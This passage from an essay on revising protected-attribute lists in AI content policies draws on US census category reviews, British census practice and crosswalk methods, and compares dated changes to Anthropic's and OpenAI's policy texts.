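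The choice of categories can change accuracy for one group while barely changing overall accuracy. When Mickel trained simple prediction programs on different combinations of the COMPAS groups, overall accuracy stayed between 67.4 and 68.0 percent, but accuracy for Hispanic defendants ranged from 61.8 to 64.7 percent. Differences this small may partly be noise.

A sheet for OpenAI's hateful-content rule could copy the list of attributes from the rule, but the reasons for choosing them would be hard to fill in because OpenAI has not explained them publicly. For a behaviour specification, the sheet should also record test results by country, including how often graders answered "the rule doesn't say", so that the next author knows which words caused problems in which countries.

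## How to revise a category list

The American government has revised its list of racial and ethnic groups twice since 1977, and each revision took years. An AI company can change its list in an afternoon and doesn't need to copy the whole American procedure, but some parts of that procedure prevent mistakes that are hard to notice afterwards.

### The American reviews

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) announced its first review of the categories in July 1993, after critics complained that they no longer suited a country with more immigration and mixed marriages. Anyone could propose a change. OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997) describes nearly 800 letters, hearings with 94 witnesses in four cities, and a committee from more than 30 agencies that considered the suggestions. Government statisticians ran three national tests, one designed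 to measure groups too small for an ordinary sample. OMB announced its decision in October 1997 and gave agencies until January 2003 to comply.

During the last round of comments, a few people asked OMB to let respondents choose both "Hispanic" and "not Hispanic", since many families are both. OMB declined because the proposal had come too late for anyone to test how it would affect the other answers. It also declined to add an Arab or Middle Eastern category, because the people who wanted one did not agree on whom it should include.

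Public comment changed one decision. The committee had recommended leaving Native Hawaiians in the "Asian or Pacific Islander" group, and about 7,000 people sent in pre-printed postcards about how the government should classify Native Hawaiians. Native Hawaiians wanted to join the American Indian category, which tribal governments opposed. OMB instead split the Asian and Pacific Islander groups. Native Hawaiians made up about 3 percent of the old category, so the figures for much larger Asian groups obscured theirs, but they would make up about 60 percent of the new Pacific Islander category. Because the postcards were pre-printed, they were closer to one argument than to 7,000, but the argument was good, and OMB solved the problem without adopting the proposed remedy.

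The second review ran only from June 2022 to March 2024, but it built on the work of an earlier group, which met from 2014 to 2018, and on a very large test from 2015. OMB also received more than 20,000 comments and held 94 half-hour listening sessions (OMB, 2024). People of Middle Eastern descent waited 27 years for their category, counting from the 1997 refusal.

### The 2015 National Content Test

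The Census Bureau sent different versions of its questions to a nationally representative sample of 1.2 million homes, then reinterviewed about 75,000 respondents to find out how they preferred to identify. Bentley and Jones, who presented the results for the Bureau, describe four differences between the versions: whether race and Hispanic origin shared one question, whether the form offered a Middle Eastern or North African category, how the instructions were worded, and whether the question used terms such as "race" and "ethnicity".

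The single question worked better for Hispanic respondents. On paper forms with two questions, 27 percent of Hispanic respondents skipped the race question. When the two questions were combined, about 70 percent ticked only "Hispanic", and far fewer people fell into the residual category. Hispanic respondents also gave more consistent answers when the Bureau interviewed them again, as long as the combined question included detailed checkboxes.

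To decide whom the Middle Eastern category should cover, the Bureau collected definitions of the region from 15 organisations and included the nationalities that appeared in more than half of them. It had also asked community members and scholars for their views at a meeting in May 2015, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2015 Forum on Ethnic Groups From the Middle East and North Africa* (2016). It then sampled extra people from groups at the edge of the definition. The table shows how people of five origins classified themselves.

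| Origin | Main answer without the new category | Chose the new category when offered |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian | White, about 80% | 85% |
| Algerian | White, over 96% | over 80% |
| Armenian | White, 90.8% | 12.6% |
| Sudanese | Black, 98.4% | 8.0% |
| Somali | Black, 96.2% | 0.0% |

Some commenters later asked OMB to count Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese as Middle Eastern or North African. OMB declined, citing these results. Organised campaigners may want a category that most of the people concerned would not choose, and a test can reveal this when counting comment letters can't. The Somali result is less decisive, though, because the forms gave "Somali" as an example under Black.

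One test is seldom enough, as other findings show. Some commenters feared that a single question on race and ethnicity would lead Black Latinos to tick only "Hispanic". The 2015 test found no significant difference in the number of Black Latinos counted. But in later interviews, about half of the participants ticked only "Hispanic", although they had ticked both "Black" and "Hispanic" when they signed up. OMB adopted the single question and made the problem a research priority.

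In 2015, the instructions that performed best in testing included the note "you may report more than one group". When agencies tested the final design years later, the same note sharply reduced the number of people who reported more than one group, and OMB removed it. A company should test the exact text it plans to publish, because a phrase that worked in an earlier draft may not work in the new one.

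Politicians can still remove a category after it has been tested. Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reports that on September 9, 2026, the Trump administration proposed removing race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. Wang (2026), in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, also describes a plan to exclude millions of residents from the count. If the government removes race and ethnicity, the census will not use the question the Bureau spent a decade designing.

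### How Britain chooses between requests

Britain's Office for National Statistics reconsiders its ethnic categories before each census, held once a decade, and Parliament approves the final questions. Before the 2021 census of England and Wales, the office received requests for 55 new tick-boxes. It compared them by how much people needed the figures, whether other sources could supply them, whether respondents would find the box clear and acceptable, and whether the results would remain comparable with those of 2011. It shortlisted boxes for Jewish, Roma, Sikh and Somali people, but the final census added only the Roma box.

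The statisticians decided against a Sikh ethnic box because they had found that some Sikhs disliked the idea, and because the census already counted Sikhs under religion. Sikh campaigners objected strongly, and the chair of one organisation went to court and lost. Whether or not the decision was right, the campaigners knew the reasons for it and could dispute them.

The British method is probably more useful to an AI company, which may get dozens of requests and can't run a national test for each. A company can also accept a request on less evidence than a census office can, because adding a group to a rule against insults takes only one more word, while a new box takes up scarce space on a census form.

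### Crosswalks

After a revision, the figures may change even if the population hasn't. In 2006, about 11 percent of people in New Zealand wrote "New Zealander" as their ethnicity. Statisticians had previously counted that answer as European, but now moved it to a residual group. The European share of the population fell from 80 to 68 percent in five years, mostly because of this reclassification.

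A crosswalk corrects for such changes. The usual way to make one is to classify a sample of people under both lists, which is called double coding. Take a new list with three groups, A, B and C, containing 700, 200 and 100 people. The old list had only A and B. A double-coded sample shows that 80 percent of the people now in C were formerly in A and 20 percent in B, while everyone now in A or B was in the same group before. The counts that are comparable with the old ones are

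A: 700 + 0.80 × 100 = 780

B: 200 + 0.20 × 100 = 220

These are estimates. If the sample included only 50 people from C, the 80 percent could easily be wrong by 11 points, so the comparable count for A would lie between about 769 and 791. The percentages also only convert new counts into old ones. Converting old counts into new ones requires the share of each old group that moved to C, which is about 10 percent of A (80 of 780) and 9 percent of B (20 of 220).

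An AI laboratory needs the same step for its safety scores. Let the numbers stand for test requests about each group, and say that a model gives a demeaning answer to 2 percent of those about A, 5 percent about B and 20 percent about C. Under the old list, the rate for A would have been

(700 × 2% + 80 × 20%) ÷ 780 ≈ 3.8%

A company that published 3.8 percent for A before the revision and 2 percent after it would seem to have nearly halved the problem. In fact, the model would be behaving exactly as before, and the worst results would have moved to another row. (The calculation assumes that requests about C fail equally often whichever group they came from. The laboratory could check this by scoring the double-coded requests separately.)

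Adding an attribute to a rule can raise the measured failure rate even when the model's answers haven't changed. If 30 of 1,000 stored answers break a rule that omits caste, and another 20 demean Dalits, adding caste to the rule raises the failure rate from 3 to 5 percent. A manager who sees only that rate might regret the change.

OpenAI has met a version of this problem. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported that the company's models followed the specification much better than they had nine months earlier, and said that policy changes might explain some of the difference. In March 2026, OpenAI again said that scoring older models against newer rules had a small effect on its comparisons. Graders could measure the effect by scoring the older and newer models under both versions of the rules. Unlike a census office, which can't go back and ask the population of 1990 a new question,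 the laboratory can run an old model again.

OMB's principles for the 1997 review required a crosswalk "at the time of adoption", but it was late. When OMB adopted the new standard, its experts were still working out how to tabulate people who chose several races, and fuller guidance on comparing old and new figures appeared only in December 2000. A crosswalk is easiest to make while both lists are in use and graders still remember the old one.

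### How Anthropic's list changed

Anthropic's usage policy provides a case of revision in AI. Dated copies show how the list of protected attributes in its discrimination clause changed.

| Date of the copy | Attributes named | How the list is left open |
|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2023 | race, ethnicity, religion, nationality, gender, sexual orientation | "such as" and "any other identifying trait" |
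| June 6, 2024 | the same | the same |
| March 6, 2026 | "national origin" replaces "nationality" | the same |
| November 26, 2026 | caste and disability added | "including" |

The first two dates are when those versions took effect. The open ending therefore goes back at least to Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023). The third copy, in ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Incitement of Violence and Hateful Behavior*, comes from an independent monitoring service and shows that Anthropic changed the list at least twice. Anthropic added "national origin" between June 2024 and March 2026, and made the other changes between March and November 2026. The first change was most likely made in the September 2025 revision of the policy, but Anthropic's announcement of that revision focused on other subjects, such as cyberattacks and political content. The company does not seem to have published a reason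 for either change.

Replacing "nationality" with "national origin" brought the list closer to American law, which uses the second phrase. The change helps a French citizen whom an employer rejects because her parents came from Algeria, since her nationality is French. But it may leave out an Indian citizen whom a landlord rejects for holding a foreign passport. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that "national origin" in American employment law does not cover citizenship. A reader in Romania, where "nationality" can mean ethnic origin, might see no difference. Adding caste took the list further from American federal law, so the revisions did not all follow one country's categories.

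The change from "any other identifying trait" to "including" is harder to judge. Taken literally, the old ending covered almost any trait, even baldness, so graders had to guess which traits mattered, as they do with "etc." In the new version, an unlisted trait counts only if it is a "protected attribute", which sounds more precise but leaves open who must protect it. Age easily qualifies because many countries ban age discrimination. Birth in Henan may not, although the old ending plainly covered it.

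Dalits and disabled people gain the most, because they no longer depend on a general phrase. Groups in a similar position that the list still doesn't name may lose protection. The Osu in Nigeria could argue that "caste" covers them, but speakers of a minority language would have less basis for a claim than before. The list is still open, but with the catch-all phrase gone, a hurried grader might assume that the eight named attributes are the only ones covered.

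Another edit in the same clause could matter more. The Anthropic texts of June 2024 and March 2026 prohibited users from "promoting" discriminatory practices. The latest text also prohibits engaging in them. An employer who quietly used Claude to screen out Dalits would not obviously have been promoting anything, but would now break the clause, which covers both the act and the attribute, caste. If complaints about caste rise next year, comparing the lists alone would not explain why, because the verbs changed too.

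### How OpenAI dates its changes

Outsiders can follow changes to OpenAI's Model Spec more easily. Since February 2025, the company has published the source text in a public repository, and an archive of released versions, so anyone can compare two editions word by word. It said at the time that it would no longer write a blog post for every update. Its release notes list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026, and Releasebot reproduces the company's note on a fifth, dated October 29, 2026.

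OpenAI's notes group smaller edits under phrases such as "minor copy edits". Anyone who compared the editions would find a new word in the list of protected groups, but might not learn why OpenAI added it, what evidence it had, or whether it changed its graders' instructions to match.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to its specification, and people from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI says updates mostly respond to public feedback, problems found during development, changes in policy, and new products. It says the specification usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. A researcher who tests ChatGPT the week after a revision may therefore be testing a model trained under the old rules. The date of the text and the date of the first model trained on it are both worth publishing.

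### Who asks for changes

Affected groups request changes most persistently. Leaders of Middle Eastern communities had been asking for a category since the mid-1990s and succeeded partly because they stayed in contact with the Census Bureau between reviews. Small or poor groups can seldom do this. A Dalit organisation in Nepal would first have to learn that a company's list exists, then find the feedback form and explain the problem in English. Companies that wait for complaints will hear mostly from well-organised groups.

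Journalists can be much faster. In 1997 several people wrote to OMB about mixed-race Americans because *Mademoiselle*, a women's magazine, had told its readers to. Within days of the stories about Gemini's images of German soldiers, Google stopped the model from drawing people. Yet publicity doesn't always change the written rules. MIT Technology Review's October 2025 investigation of caste bias was mainly about OpenAI, whose release notes have not mentioned caste since. Anthropic added the word some time after March 2026, but nothing public shows whether the article influenced that decision.

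Governments can require changes as a condition of doing business with them. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order criticises models that alter the race or sex of people in their output. Its example is an image generator that changed the race of historical figures, so press coverage of Gemini evidently helped to shape it. Vendors can show that they comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results.

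The order required OMB, which also maintains the federal racial categories, to write detailed guidance for agencies on buying unbiased AI. That guidance, issued in December 2025, tells agencies to ask vendors for their acceptable use policies, among other documents, so a federal buyer may read a company's list of protected attributes.

The order does not tell companies which groups to name, and it applies only to federal purchases. It also treats discrimination by race or sex as a fault, so a rule against such discrimination is compatible with it. Still, a company that wants government contracts might avoid adding examples about racial bias, or quietly remove some, without being asked. Anthropic lengthened its list after the order, so the order did not prevent additions, but this is little evidence of what other companies left out. If companies published a reason for each change, outsiders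 could at least ask whether a deletion was based on evidence about users or on a customer's wishes.

### A minimum record

A useful record of a change can be short. It needs to give the reason for the change, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company meant to narrow its clause. It needs to include evidence, because campaigners, journalists and officials can all be wrong about the effects of a category. It also needs dates, so that researchers can match a test to the rules in force, and a crosswalk between the old and new categories, so that they can compare scores. It needs a date for the next review because a list can otherwise stay unchanged for 27 years.

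The table shows what a company might write if it added caste to a rule against hateful content. The figures are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason | Graders disagreed about whether "etc." covered caste. We intended it to. |
| Evidence | In a test in India, graders answered "the rule doesn't say" for 30% of caste cases with the old text and 4% with the new one. Refusals of ordinary questions about caste quotas did not rise. |
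| Date | Text changed on March 2; graders' instructions changed on March 9; first model trained on the new text released on May 20. |
| Crosswalk | Of 1,000 stored answers, 30 broke the old rule and 50 break the new one. All 20 additional failures concern caste. |
| Next review | In 12 months, or sooner if graders in any country answer "the rule doesn't say" for more than 10% of cases. |

Deletions need the same entries, but if a company stops testing for caste bias altogether, no crosswalk can recover the missing scores. The company should keep running the old test for at least a year after deleting "caste" from its list, to see whether the model's treatment of Dalits gets worse.
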